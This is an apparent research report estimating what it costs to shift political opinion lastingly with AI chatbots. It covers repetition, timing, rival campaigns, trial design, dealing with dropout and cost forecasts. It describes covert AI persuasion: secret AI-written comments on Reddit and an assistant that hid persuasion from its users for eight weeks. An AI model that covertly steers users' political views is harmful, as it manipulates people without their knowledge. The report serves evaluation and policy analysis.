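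### Does repetition help?

A campaign that can't find new people can contact the same people again. The clearest evidence on how much repeated contact adds comes from recorded phone calls, though it measures turnout rather than opinion. Kling and Stratmann (2022), in *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls*, varied the number of calls people received before the 2014 midterm elections. Across all versions, the calls produced three extra votes per thousand people. With three extra calls, the effect was seven votes per thousand. With six calls, it was no longer statistically significant.

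Perhaps the repeated calls annoyed people. The result wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that the sixth call reversed the effect of the earlier ones, but the campaign still has to pay for that call. At 5 cents a call, the price in the Texas experiment described earlier, six calls to each of a thousand people cost $300. The calls would need to bring out nearly ten voters to match canvassing's $31 per vote.

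Researchers have studied repeated conversations with AI much less. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had Italian adults discuss climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how much their opinion had changed. The study had no group without conversations, so it can't measure how much a second or third conversation adds.

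It is hard to get people to return for more conversations. Of 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four, even though they came from a survey panel. The platform recorded 5,214 conversations, or more than six for every person who finished. A campaign that needs four conversations to change a mind would also pay for many conversations with people who drop out before the fourth.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people who discussed news items with a chatbot over a month. The chatbot made them 21% better on average at telling real items from fake ones while they were using it. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without its help was 15.3% lower than at the start. The benefit of each conversation didn't carry over to the next subject, so a campaign may likewise have to persuade people separately on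 each issue. However, the sample is small, and judging news differs from holding a political opinion.

Making one conversation longer seems to have limits too. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports that people changed their stance less and less as a discussion with a language model went on, and mostly kept the same stance from the 21st turn. The model's stance also shifted. When people reasoned with it step by step, they changed its response 41% of the time, so a campaign that uses long conversations also needs a model that keeps its position.

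The eight-week covert experiment found no build-up either, although its remarks were so brief and rare that it is weak evidence about repeated open persuasion. Exposure was much heavier in the Facebook advertising study by Allcott and colleagues, where the average user in the comparison group saw 132 political advertisements in six weeks, counting repeats. Removing all political advertisements for other users had no detectable effect on their opinions of the candidates. By that point in a presidential race, most people had already heard the arguments elsewhere.

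### Early, late or every month?

Because effects fade, a campaign with a fixed date has to choose between reaching people early, reaching them late and going back to them repeatedly. Suppose it has 1,000 willing people and the decision is ten months away. Each conversation costs $3.68, and the conversations initially persuade 13% of these people. The effect fades to 40% of its initial size after one month, in line with Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 findings, and to 14% after ten months, as in their 2026 follow-up. In between, it follows the curve from the section on fading in which part of the effect is permanent.

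The result for monthly repeats depends on three things that nobody has measured: how well a repeat works, what it costs, and how many people come back. The table assumes that everyone comes back for all eleven conversations, the last just before the decision. It shows three possibilities for how well repeats work and two for what they cost. A repeat might cost the full $3.68 again, or 5 cents of inference if people return on their own.

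| Plan | Persuaded on the day | Cost each, full price for repeats | Cost each, 5¢ repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, ten months before | 18 | $202 | – |
| One conversation, just before | 130 | $28 | – |
| Monthly, each repeat only restores the original effect | 130 | $311 | $32 |
| Monthly, each repeat adds a full new effect | 360 | $112 | $12 |
| Monthly, each repeat adds half as much as the last | 37 | $1,104 | $114 |

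When every conversation costs full price, a single late conversation is better value than monthly repeats under all three assumptions. Repeats are better value only if bringing people back costs almost nothing and every conversation adds as much as the first, which looks optimistic given how many people dropped out of the Italian study. If people tire of the arguments, early conversations hurt the campaign because the one just before the decision then has little effect.

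Waiting also has risks, because advertising prices may rise near the election and a campaign that waits until the last week may not find enough people to talk to. The late conversation keeps its advantage over the early one until prices rise about sevenfold. Practitioners consulted by Chen and colleagues put the real price of YouTube advertising in the 2024 election season at six to eighteen times Google's figures. Timing probably explains only part of that gap, since campaigns also pay more to reach particular voters, but an election-season premium could still cancel most of the saving.

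The early conversation looks better for a continuing policy debate, where person-months matter more than a single date. It costs about $13 per person-month over the ten months. Restoring the effect every month at full price costs about $44 per person-month, because most of the effect would have remained without the new conversation.

### When both sides have chatbots

These returns are all for a single campaign. Suppose two opposing campaigns each spend $74,000 and persuade a net 1,000 people. Each could correctly measure its cost as $74 per person, but together they would have spent $148,000 without changing the balance of opinion. Neither could safely stop alone, because it would then fall 1,000 people behind.

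In a study by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. One open conversation moved supporters of a universal basic income 0.42 standard deviations against it and moved opponents 0.22 towards it. In an evenly split population, these shifts would partly cancel, moving average opinion only 0.10 standard deviations against a basic income. That is less than a third of the 0.36 that the researchers measured as the persuasive effect.

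None of the AI experiments discussed so far had opposing chatbots argue with the same person. Someone who heard both might return to their original view, side with whichever chatbot spoke last, or stop listening to both. The closest evidence comes from the doorstep conversations about transgender people, where the effect persisted after people were exposed to opposing arguments.

The study of neighbouring markets estimated that a Senate candidate who spends $2 million more than their opponent on television advertising gains about 10,000 votes. But heavy spending rarely gives either candidate much of an advantage, because the opponent usually matches it.

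Cancellation does not explain every small effect. On Facebook, Democrats saw mostly Democratic presidential ads and Republicans mostly Republican ones, so removing the ads took away largely one-sided messages, with few opposing ones to cancel their effect. Allcott and colleagues still detected no effect in either group.

The parties may still have had good reason to buy those advertisements. A Cato Institute research brief on the study reports that $1,000 of extra spending by one party returns at most 30 net votes and $2,208 in donations. At those upper limits, a vote costs $33 and the donations more than repay the advertising. The true return could be zero, but a party that can't tell has little reason to let its opponent advertise alone.

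Opinions can also change a lot while the average stays the same. Chatbots that argue against each person's existing view would tend to pull people towards the middle, whereas campaigns that talk mainly to their own supporters may push the two sides apart. *Polarization by Design* (2025), a mathematical model of elites who shape public preferences to win future policy contests, predicts that cheaper persuasion moves society towards a highly polarised split more quickly. This result is theoretical and depends on what the elites in the model want. If it is right, two opposing campaigns could leave the average in the polls unchanged while moving voters further apart.

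## How should an evaluation be designed to measure this cost?

To measure the cost of a lasting shift, an evaluator should advertise a chatbot as a campaign would and randomly assign the people who start talking to it to either a persuasive or a neutral conversation. The evaluator should then survey both groups again weeks or months later. Detecting a lasting effect of 5 percentage points this way takes about 1,600 people per group. Randomising who gets invited and then surveying everybody would take about 16 million per group. AI developers and public institutes already test how persuasive a conversation is, but they rarely test whether the effect lasts and don't report what it costs.

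### What developers and institutes measure now

OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion in 2024. Chen and colleagues criticise that rating because OpenAI based it mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates three risks: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may still test persuasion, but the results no longer affect a model's rating under the framework.

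A 2024 Anthropic study by Esin Durmus and colleagues measured actual changes of opinion. Participants rated their support for a claim before and after reading an argument written by a person or a model. Chen and colleagues consider this a real measure of persuasion, but they point out that repeat participation by the same workers was far more common in the human-argument group. The study also used single written arguments, so it provides little evidence about conversations with current models.

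Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory danger level for what it calls harmful manipulation, which covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. The definition doesn't specify how long the change must last or what it may cost. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies by Google DeepMind with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers measured attitudes before and after a conversation, and what people then did in tasks such as a simulated investment. They also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, both with and without an explicit instruction to manipulate.

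The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has come closest to such an evaluation. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports dozens of studies, conducted over two years with more than 80,000 participants. One of them, by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared language models with human experts, measured opinions up to ten months later, and reported what the researchers paid people.

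| Evaluation | Perceived persuasiveness | Immediate change | Persistence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 (2024) | Main measure | Not the basis of the rating | No | No |
| Anthropic (2024) | No | Opinions | No | No |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | No | Opinions and behaviour | None reported | None reported |
| AISI, comparison with experts (2026) | No | Opinions and donations | 5 to 10 months | Pay rates, but no cost per lasting shift |

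*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) argues that we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. One reason is that an evaluator has to wait ten months to find out whether a conversation's effect lasts that long, while a computer can check a proof in seconds.

### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people to rate messages is quick and cheap, but the ratings rarely match the messages' real effects, according to a 2018 review by Daniel O'Keefe that Chen and colleagues cite. Noels and colleagues also treat perceived effectiveness as a proxy, not as direct evidence that people changed.

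An argument's ratings may not match its effect on opinions. Someone who already supports a policy may rate an argument for it highly, although it can't win them over. Someone who opposes the policy may dislike the argument but still soften their opposition a little. Raters may also be guessing how other people would react, which even campaign professionals do badly.

Calculating the cost requires knowing what fraction of people a message persuades, and ratings wouldn't show this even if they ranked messages perfectly. If one message scores 6 out of 7 and another scores 5, an evaluator still doesn't know whether the better one persuades one person in ten or one in a thousand.

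Before-and-after measures need a control group too. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to an AI model, but some of them might have switched even after a neutral conversation.

### The design, step by step

1. Before spending anything, choose the position to argue for, the cut-off that counts as support and the dates of the later surveys. Publish these choices, so that nobody can pick the most flattering date afterwards.

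2. Record every cost on the day it arises. Mark it as fixed or per conversation, and as a campaign cost or a research cost. Paying people to answer surveys is a research cost, because a real campaign wouldn't need the answers.

3. Randomise the invitation. Starting from a list such as a voter register, randomly choose who gets an invitation, and which wording or reward it offers. Leaving the choice to an advertising platform is risky because platforms steer advertisements towards people who are likely to click.

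4. Measure take-up, using a fixed definition such as typing one statement. This needs no survey, so it is cheap to measure precisely. About 43,000 invitations of each kind are enough to tell a take-up of 1% from one of 1.2%.

5. Once people have started, randomly assign them to the persuasive conversation or a control conversation of similar length. Velez and colleagues had their control group chat about impressions of autumn. Everyone who started stays in the analysis, including people who leave after one message, because a pushy chatbot may drive away exactly the people it fails to persuade.

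6. Survey both groups again on the chosen dates. Three dates, such as one day, five weeks and ten months, give some idea of the shape of the fading.

7. Test a conventional advertisement in the same trial. Google's danger level refers to harm beyond what would happen without generative AI, and an evaluator can't judge that without a comparison of this kind.

8. Vary the amount of spending between areas, to see what additional shifts cost.

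The advertising cost per conversation is the advertising bill divided by the number of people who start a conversation, including those who get the control conversation. If half of them get the control, dividing by the persuasive conversations alone would double the estimate.

The model may also refuse to take part. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of seven newer models, the chatbots agreed to argue their side in every conversation. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. It is worth reporting results both without the refusals, to show how persuasive the model is when it cooperates, and with them, to show what a campaign gets for its money.

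### Sixteen million people or sixteen hundred

The standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

**n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²**

Here p is the share of people who support the position, and d is the smallest difference the trial should be able to detect. The two z values set the acceptable risk of error and are usually 1.96, for a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. The square of their sum is 7.84. If half the population supports the position, 2p(1 − p) is 0.5 and the formula reduces to n = 3.92 ÷ d².

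Suppose 1% of the people invited have a conversation, and the lasting effect on them is 5 percentage points. If the evaluator surveys everyone, invited or not, the conversations raise support among the invited by 0.05 percentage points (1% of 5). Then d is 0.0005, and n is 3.92 ÷ 0.0005², or about 15.7 million people per group.

If the evaluator instead randomises people who have already started a conversation, d is 0.05 and n is 3.92 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 per group. Take-up of one in a hundred makes the difference a hundred times smaller, so the sample has to be ten thousand times larger, because the formula squares the difference.

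If a third of the participants in the smaller trial don't answer the last survey, about 4,800 people have to start a conversation. That requires 480,000 invitations if 1% of the people invited take part. At the $3.68 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid, the conversations would cost nearly $18,000, not including the surveys. Adjusting for people's starting opinions would roughly halve the sample needed if the correlation between their first and last answers is 0.7.

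David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Jasjeet Sekhon recommended this approach for doorstep canvassing in 2017. Canvassers knock on every door in the study and talk to the control group about something unrelated, so the researchers can compare only people who opened the door. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon also advised recruiting a survey panel beforehand, asking several questions on the same subject and adjusting for earlier answers.

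The cheaper design can't measure what the invitation does to people who ignore it:

**effect on everyone invited = take-up × effect on those who talk + (1 − take-up) × effect of the invitation alone**

The trial measures the effect only on people who talk, so its estimate would still be 5 points even if an irritating invitation cancelled the campaign's gains, as in the Wisconsin example. It also can't show how the people who declined would have reacted to the conversation. Some of them would talk for a larger reward, and they might be harder or easier to persuade.

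Advertisements raise the same difficulty, because most viewers barely notice them. If 14% of a video's effect in a survey carries over to the real world, as the median expert guessed, a lasting effect of 5 points in the survey would become 0.7 points. Detecting that takes about 80,000 people per group. If only 1% carries over, as Chen and colleagues assumed, it takes 15.7 million. A trial that large would be unaffordable, but one with about 93,000 people per group could distinguish between the two guesses. It would be worth funding, because whether chatbots or videos look cheaper depends on which guess is used.

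### Measuring the marginal cost

To measure the cost of growth, an evaluator can randomly assign each town a small or a larger advertising budget. The numbers in this example are invented averages per town.

| Budget | Conversations | Lasting effect (percentage points) | Lasting shifts | Average cost | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 270 | 5.0 | 13.5 | $74 | $74 |
| $2,000 | 500 | 4.9 | 24.5 | $82 | $91 |
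| $4,000 | 850 | 4.6 | 39.1 | $102 | $137 |

The number of conversations is easy to count, given enough towns to average out local differences, but the decline in the effect is much harder to measure. To distinguish a 5-point effect in one set of towns from a 4-point effect in another, an evaluator would need about 78,500 people in each of four groups. In practice, a trial can measure the marginal cost of a *conversation* and will have to assume that later recruits are about as persuadable as the first ones. The evaluator should state that assumption, since it probably understates the cost of growth.

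### How uncertain is the price?

The interval around a cost per point is lopsided because the cost of a conversation is divided by an uncertain effect. Suppose a conversation costs $4 and its lasting effect is the 1.9 scale points that Hackenburg and colleagues found in their follow-up, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. Moving one person by one point then costs about $2.10 ($4 ÷ 1.9), with an interval from $1.20 to $10. That interval extends 90 cents below the estimate and nearly $8 above it.

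Statisticians often use Fieller's interval for a ratio of two uncertain numbers. It contains every price θ that is compatible with both the measured cost c and the measured effect e:

**(c − θe)² ≤ 1.96² × (s_c² + θ²s_e²)**

where s_c and s_e are the standard errors of the cost and the effect, and the two estimates are independent. If the cost is known exactly, this gives the same answer as dividing by the ends of the effect's interval. A 10% standard error in the $4 would widen the range by only about five cents at each end. So there's little point in refining the accounts further when the effect is this uncertain. To bring the range down to between $1.70 and $2.80, the follow-up would need roughly nine times as many people.

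The other common method is the bootstrap. A computer draws a new sample from the participants, allowing repeats, and recalculates the price. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the prices form the interval. As long as each person's cost and answers stay together, this works even when costs and effects are related, for instance because long conversations cost more and persuade better.

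Both methods need care when the effect may be zero. Suppose the estimated effect is 1 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Fieller's method then gives every price above $1.60, with no upper limit, along with negative prices below −$8, which mean that the campaign is paying to move opinion the wrong way. The right conclusion is "at least $1.60 per point, and possibly no persuasion at any price". The bootstrap can hide this because it sorts negative prices below a price of one cent, which makes a campaign that backfires look cheaper than one that works.

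A simple remedy is to invert the ratio and report the effect per $1,000. In the first example, $1,000 buys 250 conversations and moves opinion by 475 person-points in total, with a range from 100 to 825. If the effect might be zero, the range includes zero but stays finite.

### People who don't come back

The best way to deal with dropout is to prevent it. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, 81% of participants completed the final survey after eight weeks of regular paid contact, compared with 66% after five weeks in Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment. But people who keep taking surveys for eight weeks may be unusual.

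For those who still leave, an evaluator can give more weight to returners who resemble them. This corrects for measured differences, such as age or starting opinion, but not for unmeasured ones. Assuming the worst about every missing person avoids that problem, but the resulting range is too wide to be much use. With a third missing from each group, the possible effects span about 67 percentage points. David Lee's trimming method is more practical. It removes the surplus returners, as in the earlier check on the immigration experiment, but does this once from each end of the scale, which gives a low and a high estimate. These estimates are close together if the groups return at similar rates, but the method assumes that the treatment doesn't make some people more likely to return and others less likely.

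I would also try again to reach 200 randomly chosen people who didn't answer, offering them $20 each. This would cost at most $4,000, and if most of them accept, their answers can stand in for those of everyone else who left.

### Which issues, and which results get published?

Testing a single issue measures the cost for that issue only. King reports that success at manipulating people in one domain didn't predict success in another, and that the models were least effective on health. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the gap between AI models and humans also varied across ten policies, from 3.0 to 9.6 points. Drawing issues at random from a long list and arguing both sides of each would give a fairer average. Testing an issue on which people are easy to persuade is still useful if the aim is to find a lower limit on the cost.

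Publication can distort the price even if every individual trial is sound. Suppose the true lasting effect is 1 point, and many teams run trials as precise as the ten-month follow-up. Only about 27% of them would find a statistically significant effect, and the average among those would be 1.9 points. If journals published only these, persuasion would look about half as expensive as it is. (That this matches the follow-up's own 1.9 is a coincidence of the invented example.)

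*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that publication bias already favours positive findings, and that researchers make it worse by not reporting harms. Registering trials before they start makes it possible to see which ones went unreported. Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg introduced the AI Trials Observatory in November 2026. A public collection of trials could help a good deal, provided it includes unfinished trials and null results as well as successes.

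### Persuading real voters

A realistic trial changes real people's opinions, and a large one could change an election. The design that invites 15.7 million people would leave about 7,850 of them persuaded, enough to decide many local races. The smaller design would persuade about 120, which is a reason to prefer it in addition to its lower cost.

In 2025, researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit to test whether the comments changed users' minds, and Reddit threatened legal action. Improve the News' *Reddit Threatens Legal Action Over Secret AI Bot Experiment* reports the defence that people don't behave naturally when they know about the persuasion, and the objection that deceiving people without their consent violates research ethics. In one set of experiments described earlier, a warning halved the effect, which supports the defence. But an evaluator can estimate the size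 of that distortion without experimenting on people secretly, by randomly varying how much the consent form reveals, within what an ethics board allows.

It is harder to decide when to debrief participants, which means telling them what the study was about and correcting anything false. Costello and colleagues persuaded people of conspiracy theories and found that later corrections reversed the effect. An evaluator who debriefs everyone on the first day will therefore remove the lasting effect that the trial was meant to measure. Waiting until the last survey leaves people with the induced opinion for months. This seems acceptable to me only if reasonable people hold the position being argued, the arguments are accurate, and there is no vote on the subject before the debriefing. Arguing each side to equal numbers of people also limits the net effect on public opinion.

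### Figures that every evaluation should report

- Total spending, divided into fixed costs, costs per conversation and research costs.
- The number of people who were invited, started talking, finished and answered each survey, separately for each group.
- The effect on each survey date, in scale points and in people, with intervals.
- The average cost per lasting shift, with its interval and date, and the number of lasting shifts per $1,000.
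- The marginal cost at the highest level of spending tested.
- The same figures for a conventional advertisement.
- The model's version and instructions, how often it refused, and how many false claims it made per conversation.

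## How can the future cost be forecast?

Over the next two years, the cost of a lasting shift in opinion will probably depend much more on how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot than on how much the chatbot costs to run. For a campaign that finds people through advertising, free inference would lower the cost by about 1%, while doubling the number of responses to the advertisements would lower it by about half.

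### From the formula to a forecast

Dividing total spending by the number of conversations gives a cost per conversation, and the formula from the first section then becomes:

**cost per lasting shift = cost per conversation ÷ (immediate effect × field discount × retention)**

For small changes, this means that:

**% change in cost ≈ % change in cost per conversation − % change in effect − % change in field discount − % change in retention**

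Suppose conversations become 4% more expensive, the effect grows by 6%, the field discount stays the same and retention falls by 1%. The cost per lasting shift then falls by about 1% (4 − 6 + 1 = −1).

Subtracting percentage changes is inaccurate when the changes are large. A 50% larger effect divides the cost by 1.5, which lowers it by a third. Subtraction would instead halve the cost, and it would make persuasion free if the effect doubled. Forecasts more than a year or so ahead therefore require multiplication and division.

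The table starts from the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid per conversation and a lasting effect of 5 percentage points.

| Change | Cost per conversation | Lasting effect (points) | Cost per lasting shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.68 | 5 | $74 | – |
| Free inference | $3.63 | 5 | $73 | −1% |
| Inference ten times as expensive | $4.13 | 5 | $83 | +12% |
| Effect 50% larger | $3.68 | 7.5 | $49 | −33% |
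| Twice the response to advertisements | $1.87 | 5 | $37 | −49% |
| Advertising prices 20% higher | $4.41 | 5 | $88 | +20% |
| Half the retention | $3.68 | 2.5 | $147 | +100% |
| Field discount of 14% instead of none | $3.68 | 0.7 | $526 | +614% |

Each row changes one input and holds the others constant, but in practice the inputs change together. If a campaign doubled its response by attracting less interested people, and these added respondents changed their minds half as often as the others, the average effect would fall by a quarter. The cost would then drop by 32% instead of 49%.

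### Where cheaper models would matter

Cheaper inference can't lower the cost by more than inference's share of it. That share is tiny when a campaign pays for advertising, but much larger in some other settings. The figures for voice calls and social media replies are invented.

| Setting | Finding the person | Inference | Inference's share | Saving if inference costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
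| Chat after a Meta advertisement | $3.63 | $0.05 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Automated voice call | $0.20 | $0.30 | 60% | 54% |
| Automated reply on social media | $0.02 | $0.01 | 33% | 30% |
| Assistant that people already use | – | $0.05 | 100% | 90% |

A voice agent calls people directly, so they don't have to click on anything first. Campaigns tried this before the 2024 elections. iNFOnews described Ashley, a phone-banking chatbot from the startup Civox that called voters on behalf of Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania. The 20 cents in the table would cover 20 calls at a cent each, assuming one person in 20 stays on the line.

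People see replies on social media without asking for them, and Chen and colleagues accept that flooding social media may prove cheaper than running a chatbot. But the price of a reply is a poor guide to the cost of changing an opinion, because a reply may persuade hardly anyone.

Cheaper inference would cut costs by the largest percentage for the owner of a popular assistant, but the actual saving would be the smallest. The owner's inference bill was already only about $1 per net persuaded person under generous assumptions, and the risk of losing customers was far larger.

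Long conversations also increase inference's share of the total cost. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) quotes a partner at the texting firm Vector Political as saying that some people talk to its agent for hours. A conversation a hundred times as long as the one in Chen and colleagues' estimate would cost at least $5 to run, which is more than the cost of the advertisement that started it.

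### Inference prices and longer answers

The price of a given level of ability is falling very fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used data up to early 2025 and found that it fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. These figures are based on the price per token (a word or part of a word), so they don't account for newer models often writing far more tokens to reach an answer.

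Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by pricing a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score in science or mathematics fell 5- to 10-fold a year for the best-value models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) finds roughly the same rate. In its example, scoring about 27% on a hard mathematics test took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, which cut the cost to about a third.

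The consultancy Gartner (2026) forecasts a much slower fall, of over 90% between 2025 and 2030, or roughly 37% a year. The forecasts don't really conflict, because Gartner's is for a model of fixed size (a trillion parameters), while the others are for a fixed level of ability, which smaller and smaller models can reach.

A forecast of the cost of persuasion barely depends on which estimate of the fall in inference prices is right. After two years, inference that now costs 5 cents would cost about 2 cents at Gartner's rate and 0.2 cents if prices fell 5-fold each year. The total cost of a conversation that begins with an advertisement would differ by half a percent between the two estimates.

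Longer outputs and bigger models could cancel the saving. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot's median output per conversation grew from 258 words in December 2024 to 614 in August 2025 and 757 in November 2025. At an unchanged price per word, that growth raises the cost of inference from 5 cents to about 15, which adds 3% to the cost of a conversation. A campaign that always uses the newest model could pay more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned at greater length. Two years at the low end of that range would raise the cost of inference from 5 cents to 45 and add 11% to the conversation's cost. At the high end, inference would cost about $16 and become the largest expense. Such an increase seems unlikely for persuasion, because a campaign can choose a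 cheaper model that argues nearly as well.

### Advertising prices

Advertising makes up almost 99% of the $3.68, so a forecast should focus mostly on its price. The best public figures are for total spending, which depends on both the price of advertisements and the number bought. Final spending for the 2025–26 cycle was $12.06 billion, according to Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). Greenwood's *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (2026) reports that this was 8% more than in 2024 and about three times the total for the 2018 midterms. Prices would have risen by 8% since 2024 if campaigns had bought the same number of advertisements, and by less if they had bought more.

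An average would also hide large differences between buyers. Wright (2026), in *Republicans are flooding Senate races with ad money, but paying a premium*, reported that Democrats were getting more television advertising for their money in several close Senate contests. A likely reason is that American law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a broadcaster's lowest rate in the weeks before an election. Outside groups accounted for 59% of Republican spending. Location also matters, since nearly half of all the money went to seven states.

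Online ad prices matter more for chatbots, and campaign money is moving online. Political Wire's *Political Ad Spending Neared $12 Billion for Midterms* (2026) quotes a report that streaming services more than doubled their political revenue and overtook cable. The combined share of spending on broadcast and cable television fell from nearly 72% in 2022 to about 61%. If this shift raises the price of online video more than the price of the ads that recruit people to chat, chatbots will look cheaper by comparison even if their own cost hasn't fallen.

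Campaign spending is also rising in years when few offices are up for election. Campaigns spent $1.86 billion in 2025, about 32% more than in 2023. Chen and colleagues bought their recruitment advertisements that offered no payment in February 2025, so a campaign recruiting just before the presidential election in autumn 2028 would probably pay more.

The published forecasts of total spending were too low. In 2025, AdImpact predicted $10.8 billion, which was 10% too low. By June 2026 it had raised its forecast to $11.6 billion (Greenwood, 2026, *2026 Will Be the Most Expensive Cycle Ever, New Estimates Show*), which was still 4% too low. The initial forecast for House races was about $2 billion, but actual spending was more than $2.4 billion. Campaign spending is far easier to predict than persuasion, so a persuasion forecast needs a much wider range than 10%.

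### More users and more campaigns

The Philadelphia Inquirer suggested in July that the 2026 midterms might be the first American elections in which a meaningful number of voters used AI to help them decide. The tenfold rise that Anthropic saw between September and Election Day comes from one company and one election, so we can't use it to estimate how fast such use is growing from year to year.

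If the number of people using an assistant doubled and each user asked about elections twice as often, the company that owns it would have four times as many chances to persuade, at the same cost per chance. A campaign that advertises an assistant would benefit only if people who are used to chatbots become more willing to click on an advertisement for one. Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots, but nobody has repeated their advertising test to see whether the response has changed.

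Campaigns are adopting AI quickly. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* cites a survey in which most political consultants said their firms already used AI regularly, and over 40% expected it to transform their profession. Much of this use doesn't involve talking to voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republicans using a company called Aaru to simulate groups of voters, poll the simulations and predict how real people would respond to an advertisement.

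Testing messages on simulated voters could lower fixed costs, which the $3.68 leaves out. If it replaced $20,000 of testing in the earlier campaign with $50,000 of fixed costs, the cost per lasting shift would fall from $174 to $134 with 10,000 conversations, but by less than a dollar with a million. Bailey and Torres predict that cheap chatbots will reduce the disadvantage of poorly funded campaigns, which seems most plausible for fixed costs. But the simulations would have to identify the right message, and experienced professionals are poor at this.

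### Rules that raise the cost

A forecaster can treat each rule as a change to one of the inputs. The rules below changed often between 2024 and 2026, so anyone using them should check that they still apply.

State laws that require campaigns to disclose that they are using a virtual assistant probably cost them little, since disclosure reduced neither the persuasive effect nor people's stated willingness to talk in the studies described earlier. A required warning about the chatbot's motives, like the one Orchinik and Rand tested, would cost much more and could double the price of an immediate shift in opinion.

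**Automated calls.** In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Under that law, callers, including political campaigns, need a person's consent before making such a call to their mobile phone, and people can claim at least $500 for each illegal call. If one illegal call in a thousand led to a $500 claim, the expected cost would be 50 cents per call, or $10 per conversation if each conversation took 20 calls. The conversation itself cost 50 cents in the table above, so the law could easily affect the total cost more than the technology does. However, the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts don't have to follow the commission's reading of the act.

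**Platforms.** Meta makes political advertisers confirm their identity, and American mobile networks make campaigns register before sending bulk texts. These requirements are a small fixed cost for honest campaigns but a recurring expense for covert operators, who must replace each blocked account. Platforms can also stop selling political advertisements altogether, as Meta and Google did in the European Union in the autumn of 2025, as new EU transparency rules took effect. This left campaigns there unable to recruit the way Chen and colleagues did.

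OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ruled out political campaigning. Two months earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its ban from nearly all campaign material to deceptive uses and voter targeting. Such bans raise the cost of changing opinions only to the extent that the best model still available is less persuasive. If a campaign had to switch to a freely downloadable model with a 20% smaller effect, its cost per changed opinion would rise by 25%. The gap may be smaller, since researchers have trained a small open model to persuade about as well as a much larger commercial one.

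### How earlier predictions turned out

In October 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general. His prediction has held up well for typed conversations about policy, since AI models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in the comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues.

The 2024 test of 24 models suggested more modest progress, with larger models likely to be only slightly more persuasive. This may well be right for 200-word messages, but conversations soon proved more persuasive, and nobody could have predicted that from a curve fitted to single messages.

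Chen and colleagues' finding that chatbots only matched campaign videos became outdated even faster. They published it in May 2025 and warned that new models might change the picture dramatically. In August they tested newer models, which clearly beat the video, but they didn't publish those results until March 2026. A forecaster who relies on the latest paper is therefore usually looking at models that developers have already replaced.

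Expectations of how much chatbots would shift opinion in everyday use were too high. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, summarised experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposing voters by 10 percentage points or more. These were open conversations that the researchers had arranged. When Velez and colleagues hid the persuasion inside an ordinary assistant for eight weeks, opinion moved by about 1 point.

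Forecasters have thus tended to underestimate how well a conversation persuades and overestimate how often people would have one. It is not yet clear whether Bailey and Torres's prediction about poorer campaigns is right, but the Wisconsin race is slight evidence against it, because the side that used an AI agent there was already outspending its opponent fifteen to one.

### Three scenarios for 2028

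These scenarios are for an American campaign that advertises a chatbot during the 2028 election season and measures opinions five weeks after each conversation. They leave out fixed costs and rewards, and assume that inference costs up to 15 cents. The ranges are judgements based on the trends above.

| Scenario | Advertising prices (from 2025) | Response to advertisements (from 2025) | Lasting effect (points) | Cost per lasting shift | With a 14% field discount |
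|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce attention | 0 to 100% higher | 0 to 30% lower | 5 to 6 | $61–$210 | $430–$1,500 |
| Stronger persuasion | 0 to 50% higher | Unchanged | 7.5 to 10 | $36–$75 | $260–$530 |
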